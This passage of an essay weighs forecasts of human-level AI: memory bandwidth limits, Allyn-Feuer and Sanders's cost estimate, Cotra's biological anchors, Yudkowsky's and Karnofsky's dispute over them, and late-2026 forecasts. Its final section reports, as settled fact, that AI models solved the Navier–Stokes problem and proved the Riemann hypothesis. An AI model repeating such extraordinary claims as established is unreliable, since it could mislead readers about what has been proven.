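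In practice the savings are smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, not six. Long conversations reduce the savings further, because the model keeps a working record of each one and users cannot share these records. By Patel and Singh's figures, the weights of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes, and the record of one 128,000-token conversation would take up 43. With four such conversations, the chips must read more data from the records than from the weights.

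Sparse models use only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token, so for one user it has to read little more than a quarter of its weights. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its weights per token, it could produce 80 tokens a second. But the unused weights still have to stay in memory, which, as Ma and Patterson note, makes sparse models demanding to run.

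Spreading the weights over many chips helps a single user directly, since each chip reads only its own share. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer of the network, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil adds a term for this delay:

number of layers × 4 exchanges × 2 microseconds × (√(number of chips) − 1)

If the trillion-parameter model has 100 layers, it runs fastest for one user on 46 chips, producing about 136 tokens a second. On a thousand chips it would produce only about 41. At 136 tokens a second, the model writes about forty times as fast as people talk. That is a large advantage, but far smaller than the factor of 10^7 between a processor's clock rate and a neuron's firing rate.

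Other hardware can go faster. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes a design by the chip company Groq that keeps the weights in fast memory on the processors and spreads the model over many of them. *LLMs can be faster* treats such chips as a hint of how fast a human-level AI might think, since no law of nature limits thinking to human speed. Ma and Patterson are less impressed, because language models soon outgrew the memory that fits on a processor, and Groq and its competitor Cerebras had to add external memory.

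Data movement also affects forecasts that extrapolate operations per second. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of NVIDIA's chips at 64-bit arithmetic grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. Arithmetic speed doubled every 19 months and bandwidth every 29. Moravec's gap of about 17 doublings would take 27 years to close at the first rate and 41 at the second. These rates are for single chips and ignore prices, but they suggest that a forecast based on arithmetic speed alone will be too early if memory bandwidth limits the machine.

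Engineers can also move some of the arithmetic into the memory, which makes a computer a little more like a brain. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* cites the company UPMEM, which reported that this cut the energy for an operation on 64-bit numbers from 3,010 picojoules to 170. Ma and Patterson doubt that this will work well for large language models, because programmers would have to divide a model among very small blocks of memory. They prefer to put processors next to the memory, on separate pieces of silicon.

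### A gap of five orders of magnitude

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, combined such arguments into a forecast of how likely *transformative AGI* was by 2043, meaning AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This is a harder target than human-level AI because it includes manual work and sets a maximum price of $25 an hour. They listed ten things that all had to happen, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results to get 0.4 percent. The least likely step, at 16 percent, was that running costs would fall below $25 an hour.

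They estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. They started from estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 and multiplied by about 1,000 because Beniaguev's group had needed a large network to imitate one neuron, and by about 100 because a neuron computes continuously, not only when it fires. They took an H100 chip to perform about 10^15 useful operations per second. The lowest rental price they found in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour, but they assumed an optimistic $2.50 for very large-scale use. At that price, a machine equal to the brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They concluded that hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains.

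Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to close only one or two of those five orders of magnitude. The rest would have to come from programs that need less computation than the brain, and they admitted that they had little idea how much an AI would need. They therefore gave equal probabilities to ten possibilities, from 10^16 operations per second or less up to 10^25 or more. Only the lowest four contribute to the 16 percent:

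| Computation needed (operations per second) | Probability | Gain needed in operations per dollar since 2023 | Probability of that gain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or less | 10% | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8% |
| about 10^17 | 10% | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| about 10^18 | 10% | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
| about 10^19 | 10% | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |

Almost two thirds of the total comes from the first row, so the result depends mainly on the 10 percent chance that 10^16 operations per second would be enough. If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 is probably enough, the probability of the step is at least 49 percent. However, the first human-level program may be much less efficient than the best possible one.

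The hardware part of the forecast has been fairly accurate so far. A Rubin chip does only about 1.4 times as many 16-bit operations per unit of energy as an H100. With 4-bit numbers, which many AI programs can now use, the gain is about 12-fold. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain, chips have therefore closed at most about one of the five orders of magnitude between them and the brain in energy efficiency.

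Their estimate of the computation needed looks worse. The factor of 1,000 for the complexity of neurons has lost much of its support, since Spieler's group later imitated the same simulated cell with about a thousandth of the computation. Current language models also use far fewer than 10^16 operations per second. Even if Kimi K3 used all of its 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, it would need only 2.8 × 10^14 operations per second to write 50 tokens a second. Such models already write long, complicated programs. They may still lack abilities that need much more computation, but the 10 percent chance for the lowest row and the 16 percent both now seem too small.

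The 2023 essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a much lower estimate of what a brain has learned, at most about 10^11 bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, even though the brain has 10^14 synapses. It concludes that one gaming graphics chip would probably be enough. If so, fetching the weights would hardly matter either, because the chip in the earlier example could read 12.5 gigabytes 640 times a second.

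Tim Dettmers, who made one of the highest estimates of the brain's computing power, is still pessimistic about hardware. He appeals to the physical reality of computation in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes the opposite case, made by its employee Dan Fu. Fu thinks AI developers leave so much of their chips' capacity unused that better software and chip design could bring another tenfold gain. Together AI sells computing services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the idle arithmetic circuits in Erdil's formula also support it.

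### Learning from few examples

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than language models are trained on. The organizers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of twelve. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is at least 130,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

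Llama 3 also learned much more than a twelve-year-old knows, including several programming languages and a large part of what people have written on the internet. Learning the basics of language may take much less text. The winning models in the 2023 BabyLM challenge, trained on no more than 100 million words, did better on its tests of grammar and understanding than some models trained on trillions.

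Children also learn from what they see and touch. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that about a million nerve fibres each carry 100 bits a second into the brain. Over thirty years of sixteen-hour days, that adds up to about 5 × 10^16 bits. At 16 bits per token, Llama 3's training text comes to 2.4 × 10^14 bits, so by this count a person needs 200 times *more* data than the model. But much of this data must be redundant, since people born blind miss most of it and grow up just as intelligent.

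The difference is clearer in practical skills. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in less than 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have logged millions of hours. The teenager starts with about sixteen years of experience with moving objects and other people, but that does not explain the whole gap, since researchers can also train a driving program on other data first.

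Copying makes up for much of this inefficiency, since every car can use what one driving program has learned. Slow learning is therefore acceptable wherever people can supply enough data, as they can for language, programming and driving. The brain keeps its advantage in work that leaves few records or in which each attempt is expensive, such as running a company.

### Learning on the job

Sutton thinks language models cannot learn on the job as a new employee does. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from 2025, Patel summarises Sutton's view that language models, however large, will need a new design to keep learning, and that this design will make the present approach obsolete. Sutton's test is whether a failed prediction changes the learner. An animal changes when it meets something unexpected, but a language model that can say what it expects a user to reply keeps the same weights when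 the user says something else.

Patel answered that models do adapt within a conversation. A model working on a mathematical problem may switch to another approach when its first one is failing, and by 2025 models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a machine can calculate the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn from experience how the physical world will respond.

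A model adapts within a conversation by using its working record, not its weights, and the record takes far more memory per token. For Llama 3 70B, the record takes up about 330,000 bytes per token. The weights hold whatever the model kept from 15 trillion tokens of training in 140 gigabytes, or about a hundredth of a byte per token. A model can therefore keep a few long documents in its working record, but not years of experience at work. It can save notes in a file and read them later, which works well for facts, such as which supplier a customer prefers, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

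Developers could update the weights during use, but new training tends to overwrite old abilities, because the same parameters serve many purposes. Updating them separately for each user would also make batching harder. If 250 users each had a model that had learned from them alone, the chip would have to fetch 250 sets of weights instead of one. Storing only small changes for each user would avoid most of the extra fetching, but would also limit how much each copy could learn.

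In 2026 a model's weights are still usually frozen while it runs. Ma and Patterson rely on this when they suggest keeping the weights in a kind of flash memory that holds ten times as much as the present stacks but wears out if programs rewrite it too often. Nothing about electronics prevents a machine from learning continually, since memory chips can change a weight as easily as read it. Researchers lack a good method for doing so, and nobody can predict from the price of computing when they will find one.

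### Fast minds in a slow world

The biologist PZ Myers has objected to the idea of speeding up a simulated brain, because the brain depends on the body and on a stream of events from outside. He argued that a fast simulated brain would be like someone in a sensory deprivation tank unless its makers also sped up a model of the whole universe.

A simulated room and body would be enough to keep a faster mind occupied, so it would not need a whole universe. But Myers is right that thinking faster does not make the world respond faster. If a project takes one month of thought and eleven months of waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster must still wait eleven months.

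Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply the same point to learning. An AI cook that bakes a hundred soufflés one after another, improving the recipe each time, takes as long as a human cook. They argue that people need 20 to 30 years of such practice to learn complex jobs. If machines had to learn the same way, human-like learning programs that arrived just before 2043 could not work as chemists or lawyers until about 2073. They give a 40 percent chance that researchers will find a faster way in time, by using simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies that share what they learn.

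A hundred copies of the cook could bake a hundred soufflés at once, but they would all use the first recipe, so they would learn less than one cook who bakes a hundred in turn and improves the recipe each time. They would still learn more than a cook who bakes only one in the same time. Lawyers and chemists also learn much of what they know from books, which a machine can read at electronic speed. In programming and mathematics, a computer can check each attempt within seconds, so a fast AI would hardly have to wait. Waiting for results is a bigger obstacle in laboratory science, manual work and management, and human-level AI has to be able to do at least the intellectual part of all three.

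### Forgetting

Exact memory may be a disadvantage. In 2017 the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued that the purpose of memory is to help an animal make good decisions, and that forgetting helps by removing outdated information and by stopping the animal from relying too much on the details of particular events, which may never recur. They compared the second benefit to methods engineers use to stop artificial networks from *overfitting*, or learning the chance details of their training examples along with the general pattern.

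Remembering details can make predictions worse. Suppose a shop's daily sales vary at random around a fixed average, typically by 10 items. A shopkeeper who predicts tomorrow's sales from one past day will typically be wrong by about 14 items, because that day's sales also varied at random. A shopkeeper who remembers only the average of a hundred days will typically be wrong by about 10.

However, the second shopkeeper does better because of the averaging, and would do just as well if the hundred daily figures were still in a ledger. A computer can also keep exact records outside the network while the network learns the general pattern. Engineers can make the network forget too, for example by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step, so that only patterns that recur often remain strong. Exact storage therefore need not cause overfitting, and the computer can return to the original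 records if the general pattern turns out to be wrong.

The benefit of losing outdated information is harder to replace. A program that searches a large store of documents has to find the few that matter now, which gets harder as it keeps more old and irrelevant material. Whatever it retrieves also takes up space in the working record. Dates and deletion rules help, but a person or a learning process has to decide what is out of date. A person who has forgotten a friend's old address cannot send a letter there by mistake, but a program that has stored both the old and new addresses needs a way to tell which is current.

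## Forecasts from the computation needed for training

Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second for the brain leaves out the computation needed to find the right program. When neural networks became the best AI systems in the 2010s, it turned out that this computation could be enormous. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, which would have taken almost a century on a machine running at Moravec's figure.

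Moravec could hardly have foreseen this. Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that programmers in 1988 wrote a chess program, adjusted some numbers and ran it, without a long training phase. In 2007 there was still no standard way to turn far more computation into better results. One of that year's winning programs in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 separate models, because a single larger network would not have done better. Once larger networks began to improve steadily with more training, forecasters could ask how much training a human-level system would need and when somebody could pay for it.

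Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020). She estimated when a company could afford to train transformative AI ("TAI"), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had in mind a system that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, which is close to human-level AI.

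### Six biological anchors

Nobody could calculate directly how much computation it would take to train such a system, so Cotra looked for comparable amounts of computation in biology. The research group Epoch AI explains these six "anchors" in *Grokking Bioanchors*.

The *lifetime anchor* is the computation a brain does while its owner grows up. Cotra used 10^15 operations per second, in line with Carlsmith's estimate, and a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

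10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

She thought a machine would need about 1,000 times as much, because GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and because babies start with abilities that evolution has given them. She also gave less weight to amounts below 10^27 operations, because companies could already afford training runs in much of that range and would probably have built transformative AI if so little were enough. The resulting median was 10^28 operations.

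At the other extreme, the *evolution anchor* is the computation done by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Nematode worms account for most of it. Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, each performing 10^4 operations per second, over 10^16 seconds, which makes 10^41 operations. She thought this would very probably be enough, since by her count the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took less computation than one second of evolution. However, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that her estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals evolve, so 10^41 is not a safe upper limit.

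Three more anchors start from the brain's power and estimate how much training an artificial network of similar power would need:

1. The brain performs 10^15 operations per second. Engineers' designs are cruder, so the network needs 10^16.
2. Judging by the networks of 2020, a network that runs at this speed has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses.
3. Larger networks need more training examples. The trend in earlier experiments suggested about 2 × 10^13 examples for a network of this size.
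4. Each example takes a certain amount of experience, which Cotra called the *effective horizon length*. It is the time the system must run before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word it is about a second, but for a skill such as running a company it could be years.

The training computation is the product of the speed, the horizon length and the number of examples. With a horizon of 32 seconds:

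10^16 × 32 × 2 × 10^13 ≈ 6 × 10^30 operations

Cotra's full calculation, which uses a range of values for each input, gives a median of 10^31. She was most uncertain about the horizon length, which she thought could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. So she split this approach into short, medium and long horizons.

The *genome anchor* also assumes a long horizon, but a network with only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Cotra had doubts about it because, by the same reasoning, a few million dollars should have been enough to train a network that learns new video games as quickly as a person does, and several attempts to do so had failed.

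| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations needed | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation over 32 years | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-like network, examples of about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | one parameter per byte of the genome, examples lasting years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-like network, examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
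| Long horizon | brain-like network, examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The weights are Cotra's own judgement, and they strongly affect the forecast because the medians span thirteen orders of magnitude.

### When somebody could afford the training

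The medians in the table assume the training methods of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra extrapolated three trends:

- **Spending.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the annual output of the leading economy.
- **Hardware prices.** A dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, and that number would double every two and a half years.
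- **Algorithmic progress.** The computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three and a half years.

A rough calculation for 2050 combines these trends. By then 1 percent of American output would be about $500 billion, and a dollar would buy 4 × 10^20 operations, so the largest training run could use 2 × 10^32. If better methods halved the computation required every three years, each operation would be about 1,000 times as useful as in 2020. The run would then be equivalent to 2 × 10^35 operations at 2020 efficiency, which is several times the median for a medium horizon but far below the long-horizon and evolution figures.

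Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Cotra's forecast as a 10 percent chance by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Cotra also tried more extreme assumptions, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists medians of 2040 for her aggressive version and 2090 for her conservative one.

These are dates when somebody could afford the training, but AI might arrive earlier or later. Cotra thought the method would overestimate the chance of AI in the next few years, because developers also need data and time for testing, and underestimate it in the distant future, because researchers would probably have found another way to build AI by then.

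Two years later, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036. She made the change mainly because she had lowered the target to AI able to do most of the work of AI research, which she thought would soon produce systems that could do everything else. Such AI might need only short-horizon training. She had also underestimated, by a factor of almost ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

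One adjustment instead moved the forecast later. Researchers had found in 2022 that developers were making networks too large and training them on too little data, so the same computation could give better results. This should bring AI closer, but Cotra had fixed the size of her network by comparison with the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more data, and so more computation to train. Some readers objected that a more efficient way of training cannot be a reason to expect AI later. The objection is sound, since engineers don't have to build a network the size of a brain.

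### Passing the lifetime anchor

Training runs had passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 by April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to 2.5 × 10^24 operations. GPT-4, released a year later, took about 3 × 10^25. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025.

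Developers seldom publish such figures for their newest models, so the size of the largest run in late 2026 is uncertain. If the largest runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year after Grok-3, they passed 10^27 in the second half of 2026.

Other estimates of the brain's computing power give other lifetime totals. With Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, the total is 10^23, which GPT-3's training exceeded in 2020. With 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range for synapses, it is 10^26, which Grok-3's training exceeded. With Dettmers's 10^21, it is 10^30, which no known training run has come near.

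None of these models reached human level when it passed its threshold. This counts against the simplest version of the power-matching view, in which a machine with a brain's power and a childhood's worth of computation should be about as capable as a person. It is consistent with Cotra's forecast, since she expected machines to need at least 1,000 times as much computation and gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent of the weight.

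### Can a figure from biology date AI at all?

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that the approach was mistaken, whichever biological quantity a forecaster chose. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thought that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either would produce intelligence.

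In his account, human-level AI becomes possible when the rising computing power available to researchers reaches the amount they need, which falls as they learn more about how to build AI. Forecasters can estimate the available computing power from hardware prices, but nobody knows how to estimate the amount needed over time, and measurements of the brain do not help.

Yudkowsky also thought that biological estimates would predictably overstate the computation needed. In 1960 the only known way to produce a mind by computation might have been to rerun evolution. Gradient descent, which shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, takes far less computation. Over thirty years researchers would probably find a method that takes even less, because they have strong incentives to look for one. He therefore expected AI sooner than Cotra did, though he gave no firm date.

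Cotra's method allows for better algorithms by halving the computation required every few years. Yudkowsky replied that past progress was not a steady halving. At her rate, methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using the methods of 2006 could then have matched any AI system of 2021 with 50 times the computing power that system used. This was impossible because nobody in 2006 could train a network with many layers.

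Computer chess shows the same difficulty. By one comparison, a modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. But no practical amount of computation would have made the 1995 program play at the standard of 2015. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the level of performance chosen, and it can be far higher for levels that the old methods could barely reach.

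The comparison with energy is less convincing. Training neural networks with more computation has fairly reliably made them more capable for over a decade, whereas supplying a computer with more electricity does not improve its programs. This is a reason to include computation in a forecast, though it does not show that the brain's total is the right amount.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the details but still found the method useful. If training a very large network would work, he argued, somebody will probably have transformative AI by the time such training is affordable, or sooner if there is a cheaper way to build it. The estimate is therefore a rough upper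 bound on the date.

Karnofsky also defended Moravec's forecast from the 1980s, which pointed to the first decades of the 21st century. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, and by that standard he thought the forecast was impressively good, given that most people assumed human-level AI was nowhere near.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about bounds. An upper bound holds only if the computation-heavy approach works, and he thought it probably would not. He suspected that a network designed like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained the same way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. In that case, Cotra's date could be either too early or too late. He admitted that this was hard to reconcile with his claim that her estimate was predictably too late.

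The evidence so far favors Karnofsky on this part of the argument. Larger training runs kept producing better models well beyond GPT-3, although developers also added reinforcement learning and sparse networks called mixtures of experts. Yudkowsky had mentioned mixtures of experts in 2021 as an example of a change that could upset Cotra's calculation if it worked. Karnofsky's bound allows for such changes because they all reduce the computation needed.

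Karnofsky accepted that if 2050 is only the latest likely date, it cannot be used to argue against someone who expects AI in 2030. Cotra herself treated 2050 as a central estimate, reasoning that practical delays might cancel out the gains from unexpected methods.

### The report card

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's method in his *Takeoff speeds report*. He added a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do part of AI research speed up further progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs to 100 percent in about three years. His model put full automation in the early 2040s.

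By 2026 even that looked late to many forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast and found that she and Davidson had predicted spending growth and the fall in hardware prices quite well. But they had ignored that companies would lengthen training runs and, above all, had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that methods would become 30 percent more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI estimated that they became three times as efficient each year.

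*Effective computation* is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better methods. In Alexander's figures, computation grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective computation grew 10.7-fold. He writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow only 3.6-fold a year, but even that figure seems too high. Cotra's long-run assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms multiply to about 2.4-fold a year, and *Takeoff speeds update*, the 2025 report card by John Crox on which Alexander relied, gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's model.

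Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her forecast she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the best image-recognition network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, than AlexNet itself had needed. The requirement had therefore halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a goal that nobody has reached. Alexander thinks she adjusted the figure in the wrong direction. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, and later studies found much faster progress on harder targets.

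Newer measurements are fairly close to Epoch AI's. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models from the Llama and Qwen families and estimates that methods become about 3.5 times as efficient each year.

The cost of running AI has fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For some scores it has fallen much faster. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within eighteen months, a 750-fold fall. Chip performance per dollar improves by only 35 to 60 percent a year, so most of the saving must come from better methods and smaller models. Evidently, the amount of computation a given ability requires depends on the method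 used, so studying the brain can't establish a fixed figure for it.

The error in the growth rate could explain most of the error in the date. The table shows when the largest training run would reach each of Cotra's medians if effective computation grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020.

| Anchor | Median operations needed | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | Growth of 10.7-fold a year |
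|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2031 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2039 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2048 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2064 | 2037 |

The anchor that Cotra weighted most heavily is reached close to her median of 2050 at the slower rate, and in 2031 at the faster rate. Alexander similarly reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 with the corrected figures.

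The new growth rates alone moved the forecast of Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes a millionfold increase in effective computation. The 2.5 percent is a guess, and Crox thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was reasonable. His scenarios for full automation ranged from 2026 to 2035, and the earliest is almost certainly wrong.

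The record partly supports Yudkowsky. The largest mistake was about how efficiently machines would use computation, an engineering fact that no study of the brain could have revealed. Crox's second correction replaced a requirement derived from biology with one based on existing AI systems. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. It uses scaling laws, which describe how a network's predictions improve with more training, to bound the computation needed.

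But the rest of Cotra's method has held up well. She was right that progress would come mainly from larger training runs, and that one could treat better methods as a multiplier on computation. Alexander adds that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning, although models started improving faster around 2024, when developers began letting them reason at length before answering. Yudkowsky was still right that AI would probably come before 2050.

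When effective computation grows more than tenfold a year, almost any requirement gives a date within a few years, so the date of 2031 does not show that Cotra's brain-based requirement was correct. The short-horizon and long-horizon figures differ by a factor of ten million, but their dates are only seven years apart. For the same reason, the dispute over how much computation a neuron performs matters less than it did to Moravec. If the brain is a thousand times more powerful than Cotra assumed, and the training requirement rises in proportion, the date is about three years later. On Cotra's original trend, it would have been seven or eight years later.

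### Forecasts at the end of 2026

According to Alexander, most current forecasts of human-level AI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and most people who give later dates expect present methods to fail. Cotra has put the chances for 2028 and for 2031 or 2032 at about five times what her 2020 model gave, which would mean roughly 25 and 50 percent. Her new forecast is for a less demanding milestone, so only part of the increase reflects a change in her view.

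Individual forecasts still change considerably. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, had a median forecast of 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, then 2033 in July 2025 after the team corrected its model.

Forecasters now often extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete instead of comparing computation with the brain. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task a model completes half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. On a new and harder set of tasks, public models reached up to 27 hours. If the same trend holds for the harder tasks, models will reach a month of full-time work, or about 170 hours, in the autumn of 2027,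 and three months of work in early 2028. The *AI 2027* team guessed that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development at a task length between a few weeks and a few months. However, METR's tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check, so the trend may not apply to all intellectual work.

The forecast date also depends on the milestone. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge jobs with AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human experts in 90 percent of fields. He gives even odds that the second will follow the first within four years, and a 25 percent chance that it will take more than ten.

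The early dates depend on growth that cannot continue for long. Crox calculated that spending on training could keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, when a leading company would need to spend close to a trillion dollars on data centres. After that, growth would have to come from cheaper chips and better methods. At recent rates, these together multiply effective computation by four or five each year, so a thousandfold error in the estimate of what AI needs would shift the forecast by four to five years instead of three. Algorithmic progress may also slow, since researchers need computation to test new ideas. If human-level AI has not arrived by the early 2030s, the amount of computation it requires will have a larger effect on the date.

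## What machines can do now that their computing power rivals the brain's

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec assumed that enough computing power would eventually give machines the mental abilities of people. If he was wrong, he wrote, researchers would someday find "specific animal or human skills that elude implementation in robots" even after robots had the power to match the whole brain. They would then have to work out what brains can do that computers cannot. In 1999 he saw no evidence of any such ability. He set no deadline, which weakens the test, because machines may gain next year a skill they lack today. But if a skill stayed out of reach for decades on hardware with more than enough power, that would be strong evidence against his assumption.

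### Computing power in 2026

NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at $999. By NVIDIA's specification, it performs 1.1 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, slightly more than Moravec's figure for the brain. The price excludes the rest of the computer, but $1,000 in 1999 is worth about $2,000 now, which is roughly enough for a complete machine. Moravec's prediction that $1,000 computers would reach the brain's power in the 2020s was therefore correct.

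The card reaches this speed only on the large blocks of multiplications that neural networks need. Moravec was counting general instructions, and the card is about half as fast on general arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, but his estimate is so rough that a factor of two hardly matters.

The table shows how many brains each of four machines could match at its rated speed. The server contains eight NVIDIA Rubin chips, and the data centre is the earlier 100-megawatt example, which contains 40,000 of them.

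| Machine | Operations per second (16-bit) | Brains at 10^14 (Moravec) | Brains at 10^15 (Carlsmith) | Brains at 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range for synapses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $999 graphics card | 1.1 × 10^14 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| One Rubin chip | 4 × 10^15 | 40 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Server | 3.2 × 10^16 | 320 | 32 | 0.3 |
| Data centre | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 1,600 |

Only the highest estimates are still hard to reach. Dettmers's 10^21 operations per second would take 250,000 Rubin chips.

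Comparing prices gives a similar result. AI Impacts calculated in 2017 that hardware would cost the same as a person once a dollar spent on buying it provided between 4 × 10^9 and 1.3 × 10^11 operations per second. The graphics card provides 1.1 × 10^11 per dollar, close to the top of that range.

The comparison is less certain for memory. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stores one byte, a brain holds as much data as 350 Rubin chips or more than 6,000 of the graphics cards. If Landauer was right that an adult remembers only about 125 megabytes, a single card could hold the memories of more than a hundred people.

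IBM's BlueGene/L supercomputer passed Moravec's figure in 2005. But Moravec was waiting for such hardware to become cheap, because nobody would use a supercomputer to run one robot. By his standard, the test of his forecast began only a few years ago.

### Mathematics

Machines have gone furthest in mathematics. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI published the same model's results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63 percent of them and solutions of special cases for another 27 percent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about one in eleven.

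One of these results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about certain points, the zeros of the zeta function, that determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that these zeros lie in a strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. OpenAI's model ruled out a quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge chose the starting point, a combination of two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. He wrote in the announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Claude then went far ahead of him.

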